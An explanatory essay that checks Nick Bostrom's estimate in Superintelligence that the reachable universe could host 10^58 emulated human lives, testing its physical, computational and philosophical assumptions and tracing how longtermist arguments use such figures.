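# Nick Bostrom's estimate that the reachable universe could hold 10^58 emulated human lives

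## What Bostrom estimated and how the calculation works

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, is about what might happen once machines think much better than people do. In Box 7, Bostrom asks how much a civilization starting from Earth could ever do with the matter and energy within its reach, which he calls the cosmic endowment. He estimates that it could power at least 10^85 elementary steps of computation, enough for computers to host at least 10^58 human lives, each a hundred years long.

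The number 10^58 is a one followed by 58 zeros. Roughly 10^11 people have lived so far, so Bostrom's figure is about 10^47 times as large. The calculation is short and almost entirely multiplication. Multiplying powers of ten only requires adding their exponents, so a reader can check every step by hand.

### Where the box stands in the book

Box 7 comes near the end of the sixth chapter, "Cognitive superpowers". Bostrom argues there that a machine with a big enough lead in a few skills, such as strategy, hacking or technology research, could use them to acquire the rest. He then asks how far such a system's power would extend if nobody could oppose it.

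Bostrom answers with what he calls the wise-singleton sustainability threshold. A singleton is a political order that coordinates itself internally and has no outside rivals. He calls it wise if it is patient and takes existential risks seriously, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A system passes the threshold if it could, unopposed, go on to colonize and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is low enough that humanity's present technology and intelligence would already pass it if humanity were a wise singleton.

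Box 7 estimates how much lies beyond that threshold. *Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 post for an online reading group on the book, therefore ends its summary of the chapter with the estimate, right after explaining the threshold.

### How many stars a civilization could reach

Bostrom starts from a technologically mature civilization that can build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that use material they find on arrival to make other machines and copies of themselves. Because each copy can launch further copies, the civilization needs to send out only one probe to begin settling the universe.

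The number of reachable stars is finite because nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is speeding up. A sufficiently distant galaxy recedes too fast for any probe from here to catch it. Bostrom estimates that probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light could reach about 6×10^18 stars, and probes at 99% could reach about 2×10^20. Nearly doubling the speed multiplies the number of stars by about 33 because faster probes can reach more distant galaxies before expansion puts them out of range, and the number of stars within a given distance grows with the cube of that distance. He adds that a small fraction of the solar system's resources would supply the energy for either speed.

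### Lives on planets and in space habitats

Bostrom first estimates how many biological humans, rather than emulated ones, could live around those stars. He assumes that 10% of stars have a planet that is habitable or could be made so, that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years, and that each life lasts a century.

A billion people on a planet for a billion years is 10^18 person-years, or 10^16 lives of 100 years each. If a tenth of the 2×10^20 stars each have one such planet, there are 2×10^19 planets and 2×10^35 lives, which Bostrom reports as around 10^35. The calculation doesn't require anyone to survive an intergalactic voyage. In a note, he suggests that people could travel as information, and machines at the destination would synthesize human DNA, then incubate and raise a first generation.

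Bostrom considers 10^35 much too low. A civilization could raise the total by at least a couple of orders of magnitude by building new Earths from uninhabitable planets and interstellar gas, or by housing people more densely. It could add many more orders of magnitude by living in space habitats instead of on planets. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed that people could live on the inner surface of huge hollow cylinders in space, which would spin to simulate gravity. With O'Neill cylinders, Bostrom's total rises to perhaps 10^43 lives. He does not break that figure down, but divided among 2×10^20 stars it comes to 5×10^22 lives per star, about five million times what he allowed for one inhabited planet.

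### Lives in emulation

The remaining fifteen orders of magnitude come from replacing biological people with emulated ones. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its mental life. As a rule of thumb, Bostrom counts a simulation of a human brain as an emulation only if it can express coherent verbal thoughts or learn to do so. In Box 7 he supposes that these emulated people live rich and happy lives and meet one another in virtual environments. The number of lives then depends on how much computation the stars can power and how much one life requires.

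Bostrom assumes that each star has a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures most of the star's output. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960. Bostrom estimates that a sphere around a Sun-like star would yield 10^26 watts (the Sun's actual output is nearer 4×10^26).

The number of operations a star's power output can support depends on the energy each operation takes. Bostrom relies on a result published in 1961 by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the machinery. Ordinary computers erase bits all the time. For example, a circuit that takes in two bits and puts out one loses information, so the output isn't enough to determine the inputs. Engineers call such computation irreversible.

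Bostrom sets the temperature at 300 kelvin, about 27 °C. At that temperature, one erg of energy allows at most 3.5×10^13 bit operations, according to *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so each operation needs at least about 3×10^-21 joules. Dividing 10^26 watts by that energy gives 3.5×10^46 operations per second. Using the Sun's true output gives 1.3×10^47, so Bostrom's rounded figure of 10^47 is reasonable. To come this close to the limit, he assumes "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, in the form of nanometre-scale mechanical parts. He also counts one erased bit as one operation, and the final number depends on that choice.

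Multiplying 10^47 operations per second per star by 2×10^20 stars gives 2×10^67 operations per second, which Bostrom states as about 10^67. He writes that a typical star keeps its brightness for some 10^18 seconds (32 billion years), which brings the total to 10^85 operations. Earlier in the book, he estimated that simulating every nerve cell's activity in the whole history of life on Earth would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations.

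Bostrom takes 10^18 operations per second as a typical estimate for running one emulation. A hundred years contain about 3×10^9 seconds, so a hundred-year life requires about 3×10^27 operations, which he gives as "some 10^27". These are subjective years, meaning time as the emulated person experiences it. Running the emulation twice as fast would take twice the computing power for half as long, so speed doesn't change the number of operations per life.

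Dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58. The whole calculation fits on one line:

lives = (stars × operations per second per star × seconds of starlight) ÷ (operations per second per mind × seconds per life)

Bostrom rounds at nearly every step, but this hardly raises the final estimate. His inputs give 6×10^57 lives if the intermediate results are not rounded, compared with his figure of 10^58.

The probes' speed matters more. In the digital part of the box, Bostrom does not say which of his two star counts he uses, but only the larger one gives 10^67 operations per second.

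| Step | Probes at 99% of light speed | Probes at 50% of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stars reached | 2×10^20 | 6×10^18 |
| Operations per second, all stars | 2×10^67 | 6×10^65 |
| Operations over 10^18 seconds | 2×10^85 | 6×10^83 |
| Emulated lives, at 3×10^27 operations each | 6×10^57 | 2×10^56 |
| Biological lives on planets | 2×10^35 | 6×10^33 |

The total reaches 10^58 only with the faster probes. With the slower ones it is about 2×10^56, so "at least 10^58" does not hold for both of the cases Bostrom describes.

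At 10^47 operations per second, a single star could run 10^29 emulations at a time. If the emulations run at ordinary human speed, about 300 million hundred-year lives fit one after another into the star's 10^18 seconds, for a total of some 3×10^37 lives. That is more than a hundred times the 10^35 biological lives that Bostrom allows for all the habitable planets in the reachable universe. So a civilization that never left the solar system, but ran emulations on the Sun's full output, could support more lives than a biological civilization living on planets across billions of galaxies. Most of the difference between 10^35 and 10^58 therefore comes from Bostrom's assumptions about minds and computers. The choice between his two probe speeds adds only about one and a half of those 23 orders of magnitude.

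### A lower bound on what could exist

Bostrom calls 10^58 a lower bound and says the true number is probably larger, because his assumptions about the efficiency of computronium are "quite conservative". He also assumes that the observable universe contains no other civilizations, since they may already have claimed some of the stars he counts by the time the probes arrive. In a note, he assumes that current physics is right about how far anyone can travel, but allows that a superintelligent civilization might get around limits that now look absolute.

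Bostrom's "at least" estimate combines two kinds of input. He describes his star counts as close to upper bounds on how much matter humanity's descendants could acquire. Even at the speed of light, they could reach only about 6×10^9 galaxies. His figure for computation per star is a lower bound, taken from designs that engineers have already sketched. The product is therefore a lower bound only for a civilization that sends out very fast probes and uses practically every star they can reach.

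The estimate is also a bound on capacity, similar to what ecologists call a carrying capacity, the largest population that a region's resources could support. Bostrom gives no probability that humanity will survive long enough to build the probes, that it will want to build them, or that whoever controls the stars will spend the energy on human lives. Estimating how many future people to expect requires those probabilities, and estimating what an action today is worth also requires knowing how far the action shifts them. Box 7 doesn't estimate that shift either. Bostrom makes a related point at the end of the chapter, where he writes that "'could' is different from 'would'" about whether a superintelligence would use its powers at all.

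### What the estimate leaves out

Bostrom names several ways to get more computation from the same stars and puts none of them into the sum.

In principle, a civilization could use reversible computers to carry out far more operations with the same energy. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it erases few bits, and Landauer's limit applies only to erasure.

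The civilization could also compute at colder temperatures. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so machinery at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as machinery at 300. *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the formula to a computer that runs on the Sun's whole output at 2.73 kelvin, the present temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. The result is about 1.5×10^49 bits per second, roughly a hundred times Bostrom's figure for one star. The post was later edited to describe this result as a lower bound rather than a maximum, on the ground that computers can get below the Landauer limit. Bostrom has in mind a civilization that waits for the universe to cool further before it computes.

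Then there are sources of energy other than starlight. Bostrom's example is dark matter, the unseen material that outweighs ordinary matter several times over.

Bostrom also mentions two constraints that could lower the estimate. A computer that performs many sequential steps very quickly has to be small, because signals take time to cross it, and a civilization can store only a limited number of bits. The size constraint matters less for a vast number of separate minds running in parallel than for one enormous mind. Bostrom leaves both constraints to "a more detailed analysis".

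### His figures of 2003 and 2013

Box 7 was Bostrom's third published estimate of this kind, and the three results look very different. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated 10^38 human minds. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimated 10^54 years of emulated human life, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

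| | 2003 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | about 2×10^19 (implied) | 2×10^20 |
| Operations per second per star | 10^42 | 10^42 | 10^47 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^17 | 10^17 | 10^18 |
| Duration | none (minds at one time) | 5 billion years | 32 billion years |
| Result | 10^38 minds | 10^52 lives | 10^58 lives |

The 2003 figure counts the minds that could be running at any one moment, while 10^52 and 10^58 count every life over the whole period. The matching figure from Box 7 is 10^29 emulations per star times 2×10^20 stars, or 2×10^49 minds at once. That is 2×10^11 times the 2003 figure. The wider reach multiplies the figure by 2×10^7 and more efficient computers multiply it by 10^5, while a higher estimate of the computing power each mind needs divides it by ten.

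By 2013 Bostrom had moved from one supercluster to the accessible universe, but he still used the futurist Robert Bradbury's figure of 10^42 operations per second per star. Between 2013 and 2014 the total grew by nearly six orders of magnitude, almost entirely because Bostrom dropped Bradbury's figure. At 10^26 watts per star, 10^42 operations per second implies 10^-16 joules per operation. The 2014 figure in Box 7, 10^47 operations per second, implies 10^-21 joules, which is at the Landauer limit. More stars and a longer supply of starlight together raise the total by a factor of about 60, while the assumption that each mind needs more computation lowers it by a factor of ten.

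## How well the physical and technical assumptions hold up

Bostrom's two star counts match galaxy counts that two of his Oxford colleagues published a year earlier. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that probes could reach 1.16×10^8 galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.13×10^9 at 99%. At 5×10^10 stars per galaxy, that makes 5.8×10^18 and 2.1×10^20 stars, which round to Bostrom's figures. The number of stars per galaxy is, if anything, low, since Armstrong and Sandberg put the Milky Way's count at 2.5×10^11.

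### Launching the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg asked whether one solar system could start settling every reachable galaxy. They considered only machines that known physics permits, and used examples from nature to estimate their size. An acorn, for instance, weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a factory that makes more acorns. They assumed a replicator of 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence and manipulator arms, with 500 tonnes as an upper bound.

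The power comes from a Dyson swarm built out of Mercury. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface, which provide the energy to mine material and launch it into orbit. Five years later, that material has been made into working collectors, which beam energy back to speed up the mining. The growth is exponential, so Mercury is used up after 31 years, most of it in the last four. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch. A third of the Sun's output is 1.3×10^26 watts, close to the 10^26 that Bostrom allows per star.

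With that much power, the launch is quick. The most demanding design is a 15-tonne probe that travels at 80% of light speed and brakes with fusion rockets. Sending two to each reachable galaxy takes about six hours of the swarm's output. The figure of 10^58 depends on probes that travel at 99% of light speed, which weigh only 5 kilograms each and take a little over two hours of output to launch. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, the longest launch would take 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the billions of years of travel.

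Surviving the trip and stopping at the destination are harder. To brake a 30-gram replicator from 99% of light speed, an antimatter rocket needs a launch mass of about 3 kilograms, and a fusion rocket needs more than a billion tonnes. Travel at that speed therefore requires either far more antimatter than physicists have made, or probes that coast until the expansion of the universe has slowed them down.

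A dust grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy an unshielded probe at that speed. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a cross-section of one square centimetre and get 31, which they round up to 40. The number grows exponentially with cross-section, to more than 900 at two square centimetres and about 7×10^14 at ten. They think they have overestimated the dust, and a shield flying ahead of the probe might help, but the fast design leaves little room for a larger probe or more dust.

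If probes can't travel as fast as the estimate assumes, fusion probes at 80% of the speed of light would still reach 7.6×10^8 galaxies, which would lower the number of lives by a factor of only about five.

### How far the probes get

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that light leaving Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls this region the affectable universe and estimates that it holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, which is 5 to 500 times Bostrom's figure of 2×10^20. Only a little of that gap comes from Ord's use of light speed, and most comes from the number of galaxies and the number of stars they contain, which astronomers don't know precisely.

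Ord also gives a more favorable estimate for slow probes. A craft that maintains half the speed of light covers half the distance that light does, so it reaches an eighth of the volume. Armstrong and Sandberg's slow probes do much worse because they accelerate once and then coast, while the expansion of space steadily slows them. Probes that stopped along the way and got back up to full speed each time would travel about twice as far and reach roughly eight times as many galaxies. That would make up most of the loss in Bostrom's slower case.

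The date of departure makes little difference. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, which is one in every five billion. By Ord's figures, waiting a million years would put 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%.

### If dark energy is fading

These distances assume that dark energy, whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and w is −1 if the density is constant. Ord shows that any fixed value between −1 and −1/3 still leaves a finite number of reachable galaxies. If w is above −1/3, the expansion stops accelerating, and a probe could keep reaching new galaxies forever.

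Some evidence that w changes has emerged since 2024, and it grew stronger in 2025. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, found signs that dark energy is weakening. Physicists usually give the strength of such evidence in sigma. A three-sigma result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and they generally want five sigma to announce a discovery. *The Lifespan of our Universe*, discussed below, puts the 2025 evidence at 4.2 sigma. In August 2026, Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added a more precise measurement of the early expansion. They got 2.7 sigma when they combined DESI with the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, and 3.2 when they also included exploding stars. A review, *Is Dark Energy Dynamical in the DESI Era?* (2025), calls the preference for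 changing dark energy mild to moderate.

Astronomers disagree about whether dark energy is fading. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by the result. The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou says, "I'm more confident than that that their interpretation is wrong."

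If the effect is real, its consequences for Bostrom's number depend on what dark energy does next, which current data barely constrain. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possibilities, two of which are that dark energy recovers its strength or that it fades towards zero. If it fades, matter would dominate again and the universe would keep expanding ever more slowly. On Ord's reasoning, this would remove the limit on reach, though he doubts that the gain would be infinite, because most matter may have decayed by the time the later probes arrive.

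Dark energy could also turn negative and pull everything back together in a Big Crunch. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) fits one such model to the data and puts the end about 20 billion years from now. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds a 93.8% preference, within a different model, for a future that may end in collapse. A crunch in 20 billion years would cut short the 32 billion years of starlight that Bostrom counts, and travel would take up part of the remaining time. These results depend on particular models, and the evidence for any change in dark energy is still short of five sigma, so the finite reach predicted by the standard theory remains the sensible default.

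### Other civilizations

Bostrom assumes that there are no alien civilizations. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, dropped that assumption. It introduced what Hanson calls "grabby" aliens, which expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and keep new civilizations from arising there.

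Hanson and his colleagues start by asking why humanity appeared only 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. If life must get through several very unlikely steps before it produces a technological species, most such species should appear much later, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years. They propose that grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, so a species like ours can only arise before that happens. Their model predicts that each grabby civilization ends up with between 10^5 and 3×10^7 galaxies. If humanity became one, its share would be roughly 100 to 40,000 times smaller than the 4×10^9 galaxies behind Bostrom's estimate.

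An empty sky is only weak evidence against this. Ord explains that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light becomes visible only once it has come halfway here, and a faster one gives even less warning. A stronger objection is that humanity may not be especially early. If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, no deadline is needed to explain humanity's timing. Still, a loss of two to four and a half orders of magnitude is larger than any difference the choice of probe speed can make.

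### How much starlight there is

Bostrom's assumption that every star has a Sun-like output holds up on average. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, but a minority of very bright ones makes up for them. Ord puts the luminosity of the Milky Way at 4×10^37 watts. Divided among 2.5×10^11 stars, that is 1.6×10^26 watts each, slightly more than Bostrom's figure.

Bostrom assumes that each star produces a Sun-like output for 32 billion years, or 10^44 joules in total, but bright stars burn out sooner than that, and the Sun will shine for only about 10 billion years. According to Ord, the average star has half the Sun's mass and will turn less than 0.1% of that mass into light, which gives at most 9×10^43 joules. This is slightly less than Bostrom's figure, and it includes light emitted before anyone could arrive to collect it. Half of the reachable galaxies would take more than 30 billion years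 to reach, even at the speed of light. New stars will keep forming, and the smallest last for trillions of years, so the loss is perhaps one order of magnitude.

A civilization that could do more than collect starlight would easily make up this shortfall. Matter spiralling into a black hole converts 5.7% of its mass into light, at least 57 times the fraction that stars convert. Ord notes that the engineering obstacles are considerable.

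### What counts as an operation

Bostrom counts one erased bit as one operation. Estimates of what a brain simulation needs usually count floating-point operations, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers many digits long, so the two units differ greatly in size.

A computer that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and keeps only a 32-bit answer starts with 64 bits and ends with 32, so it erases at least 32. An ordinary chip erases more, because it breaks the multiplication into thousands of small logical steps, most of which also lose information. A reasonable figure for a conventional design is 10^3 to 10^4 erased bits per operation. If Bostrom's 10^18 operations per second per mind are floating-point operations, his estimate of 10^58 lives falls by between one and a half and four orders of magnitude.

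If each operation required 10^4 bit erasures at room temperature, it would use 3×10^-17 joules, about a third of the 10^-16 joules implied by Bradbury's older figure. That would undo most of the jump between Bostrom's 2013 and 2014 estimates.

Bostrom assumes that 10^26 watts can run 10^29 emulations, or a thousandth of a watt for each. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so the emulations would be 20,000 times as efficient. No law of physics forbids this, but "quite conservative" is a poor description of the assumption. At 20 watts per mind, the same starlight would support about 3×10^53 lives.

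### What one mind costs to run

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the computing power needed depends on how much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). A model that tracks only when each nerve cell fires needs about 10^18 floating-point operations per second, the figure in Box 7. Adding the electrical behaviour of the different parts of each cell raises this to 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10^25. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, it would need 10^43. Bostrom's total would then fall to about 10^33 lives, fewer than he estimates for ordinary people living on planets.

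Joe Carlsmith's estimates in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) are lower. He thinks 10^15 operations per second are more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 are needed below 10%. But he is estimating the computation needed to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. A machine could perform all of them without being a copy of anyone's brain, so his estimates apply to Box 7 only if the future minds don't have to be strict emulations of human brains.

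The estimate assumes that emulating a human brain takes about 10^18 operations per second. The plausible range is 10^15 to 10^25, which could raise the total by three orders of magnitude or lower it by seven. No other input could lower the total as much, and astronomical observations can't narrow the range.

### Reversible and colder computers

The upward corrections that Bostrom left out could be much larger. A reversible computer avoids erasing its intermediate results by storing them all, copying out the answer and then running backwards to its starting state. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the machine still uses energy to erase bits whenever it clears new memory or corrects an error, and that errors are certain over a long enough time. Reversible computing therefore increases the amount of computation possible with a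 given supply of energy by an unknown but finite factor.

Sandberg and his colleagues focus on temperature. A computer can't get colder than its surroundings without using extra energy, so for now the background radiation, at 2.7 kelvin, limits the gain from cooling to a factor of about a hundred. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it reaches a minimum near 3×10^-30 kelvin, set by the faint radiation that an accelerating universe always contains. A joule saved until then would erase 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. They suggest that we see no aliens because the aliens are dormant until the universe gets colder.

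Ord notes that the computer would have to run extremely slowly to stay cold, since every erasure warms it up, and that reliable hardware may be impossible at such low temperatures. The civilization would also have to store its energy for a trillion years instead of using starlight as it arrives.

Charles Bennett, one of the founders of reversible computing, raised the more basic objection with Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel (2019). Erasing a bit means moving disorder out of the computer, and Landauer's formula gives the energy required when the disorder goes into a heat bath. But the disorder can go into anything that isn't yet fully disordered, one bit for one bit, whatever the temperature of the sky. Sandberg and colleagues had mentioned this possibility, adding that someone would presumably have to do work to create such a store of order unless nature supplied one. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel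 reply that today's universe is full of such stores. If they are right, a civilization gains nothing by waiting. Their argument doesn't show that the total is small, however, because the same stores are available now.

In their 2004 paper *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated an upper limit on how much information could ever be processed. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning all the matter they find into radiation and beaming it home. About 3.5×10^67 joules would arrive, because the expansion of the universe cuts off anything sent from more than halfway to the horizon, and the other beams weaken on the way. At the lowest temperature the universe will ever reach, that is enough energy to process 1.35×10^120 bits.

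This ceiling is 35 orders of magnitude above Bostrom's 10^85. Only about three of those orders come from using more energy than starlight provides, and the other 32 come from computing at lower temperatures. The ceiling also applies to a single place that collects all the energy it can. Separate societies that never sent anything back to that place could together do somewhat more, but Krauss and Starkman estimate that all the energy within the horizon is only 64 times what reaches the centre.

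The table below leaves out the gain from waiting. In the pessimistic column, rivals leave humanity 10^5 galaxies, a tenth of the starlight remains to be collected, each operation erases 10^4 bits, and an emulation must include the electrical detail of each nerve cell. The optimistic column uses Ord's highest star count, power from black holes, one bit erased per operation at 2.7 kelvin, and Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second. Neither outer column is a forecast, because each combines four extreme assumptions.

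| Input | Pessimistic | Bostrom (2014) | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 5×10^15 | 2×10^20 | 10^23 |
| Energy collected per star (joules) | 10^43 | 10^44 | 5×10^45 |
| Energy per operation (joules) | 3×10^-17 | 10^-21 | 3×10^-23 |
| Operations per second per mind | 10^22 | 10^18 | 10^15 |
| Lives of 100 years | 5×10^43 | 6×10^57 | 5×10^66 |

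## How the number is used to argue that the stakes are astronomical

Even the pessimistic inputs leave room for 5×10^43 lives, and philosophers have used far smaller numbers to argue that preventing human extinction matters more than almost anything else. A large number isn't enough to establish that. The argument needs five premises:

1. Vast numbers of people could live in the future.
2. Emulated people would matter morally, and their lives would be good.
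3. The value of the future grows in proportion to the number of good lives in it.
4. People can act today in ways that change the probability that those lives will exist.
5. People should choose whatever has the highest expected value, even when most of that value comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If 10^58 good lives are possible, an action that raises their probability by 10^-40 adds 10^18 expected lives, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts all five premises should therefore care more about a tiny reduction in existential risk than about nearly any benefit to people alive today.

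### Bostrom's three versions

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put preventing extinction ahead of settling space sooner. He estimates that each century of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or some 10^29 every second, so bringing settlement forward by one second would seem to do more good than any ordinary charity. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a very small fraction of what extinction would. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

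The number of possible lives doesn't affect the comparison between delay and extinction, because the losses from both are proportional to it. Safety matters more than speed by the same ratio whether the supercluster holds 10^38 emulated people or the 10^23 biological people Bostrom also considers. Ord's figures on receding galaxies support Bostrom, since it would take about 50 million years for 1% of them to move out of reach.

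In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom compares reducing existential risk with saving lives today, and the number does matter for this comparison. He starts with 10^16 lives, the same total that Box 7 gives for one inhabited planet. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10^8 (100 million) lives.

He then argues that even if his larger figure of 10^52 emulated lives has only a 1% chance of being correct, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do as much good as saving a billion people a hundred billion times over. His arithmetic is wrong. One per cent of 10^52 is 10^50, and the reduction in risk is 10^-20, so the expected gain is 10^30 lives. That is a billion lives 10^21 times over, not the hundred billion (10^11) times he gives. His result is too low by a factor of 10^10,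 but his conclusion would hold even if it were too high by the same factor.

Bostrom ends Box 7 of *Superintelligence* by discussing the quality of those lives. If a single teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one life, he writes, the tears from 10^58 lives could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that "it is really important that we make sure these truly are tears of joy." The all-powerful machine he imagines in the chapter could settle the stars without making anyone happy, so survival alone wouldn't secure what he cares about.

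### From possible lives to expected lives

Bostrom's figures leave open how many people to expect. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, a report on this question for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Newberry (2021) describes several possible futures, works out how many lives each would hold, and invites readers to supply the probabilities.

If humanity never leaves Earth, he assumes about ten billion lives per century, so the total depends on how long humanity lasts. Our species' survival so far suggests at least another 87,000 years before some natural disaster ends it, while the record of mass extinctions suggests tens of millions. For the Solar System, he multiplies Earth's population by two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. For digital people, he assumes that 1% of the available power goes to running minds that each use 20 watts,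 as a human brain does. This is far more power per mind than Bostrom allows.

| If humanity settles | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^13 to 10^16 | 10^18 |
| The Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| The Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| The affectable universe | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry estimates the expected total at about 10^30, which is hard to reconcile with his table. The average can be that low only if the chance of the 10^54 scenario is no higher than about 10^-24, yet he also writes that it would be unduly sceptical to think intergalactic travel close to impossible.

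Newberry also works out the total for an extremely sceptical reader, who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. This reader expects a trillionth of future resources to go to digital people, who use them a billion times as efficiently as biological people do. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives, but the inputs he lists give about 10^23, because the digital share is too small to matter and a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10^27 lives is 10^23 expected lives. He doesn't explain the gap. The corrected figure is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

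Some philosophers think that probability alone rules out such a future. According to the doomsday argument, which Newberry credits to Brandon Carter, people should expect their place in the order of all human births to be ordinary. If 10^30 people will ever live, everyone born so far is among the first 10^-19 of them. Being born that early would be an astonishing coincidence, so the total is probably much smaller.

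Newberry replies that the reasoning is contested. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all possible observers. This makes a larger total number of people more likely, because it includes more people one could have been, and the effect exactly cancels the doomsday argument. Newberry also replies that the argument supplies only a starting estimate, which other evidence can revise.

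His remaining reply is that, given infinite time, the doomsday argument itself implies an infinite expected population. According to the argument, the chance that the total number of people ever born will be more than k times the number born so far is 1/k, which gives an infinite average only if the population has no upper limit. With a limit of 10^58, the average is only about 10^13, or a hundred times the number born so far. Anyone who thinks the universe is finite therefore has to rely on the other two replies.

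### What Greaves and MacAskill do with the figures

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. They use Newberry's table but leave out its largest scenario, the affectable universe. They argue that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future people is at least 10^24. Because that figure might rest on tiny probabilities of speculative futures, they also consider 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth and never creates digital minds.

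They have since published a version of the paper in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Greaves edited with Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023), another chapter of that book, cites them for a lower bound of 10^14 lives, and for 10^18 to 10^45 with space settlement or digital minds.

The 2021 paper compares several ways of reducing risk with handing out bednets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. These are its estimates of the lives that $100 would save or add in expectation:

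| Use of the money | 10^24 future people | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

All three uses are estimated to do more good than bednets if there will be 10^18 future people. With 10^14, only AI safety does, and its estimate has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

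None of these comparisons requires a number close to 10^58. Greaves and MacAskill believe the true expected number is well above 10^24 but don't argue for a higher figure, because it would make little difference to their argument. The difference between 10^24 and 10^58 matters only to someone who wants to justify acting on much smaller changes in risk.

### Would emulated people count?

The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so a simulation of a brain need not produce a mind. Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by the job it does in a system, so any system where that job gets done has the state. On this view, a simulated mind is like a simulated calculator, which really does add. Greaves and MacAskill side with the functionalists, writing that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind support digital consciousness.

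No experiment has settled whether emulations would be conscious, so a supporter of the argument will treat this as one more probability. A 1% chance that they are conscious would still leave 10^56 expected lives. If they aren't conscious, Bostrom's 10^43 people in space habitats remain. But filling the universe with emulations would be a gamble on one fact about minds. Assuming the emulations run on similar machines, either all of them are conscious or none are, so the result could be a universe full of computers that aren't conscious.

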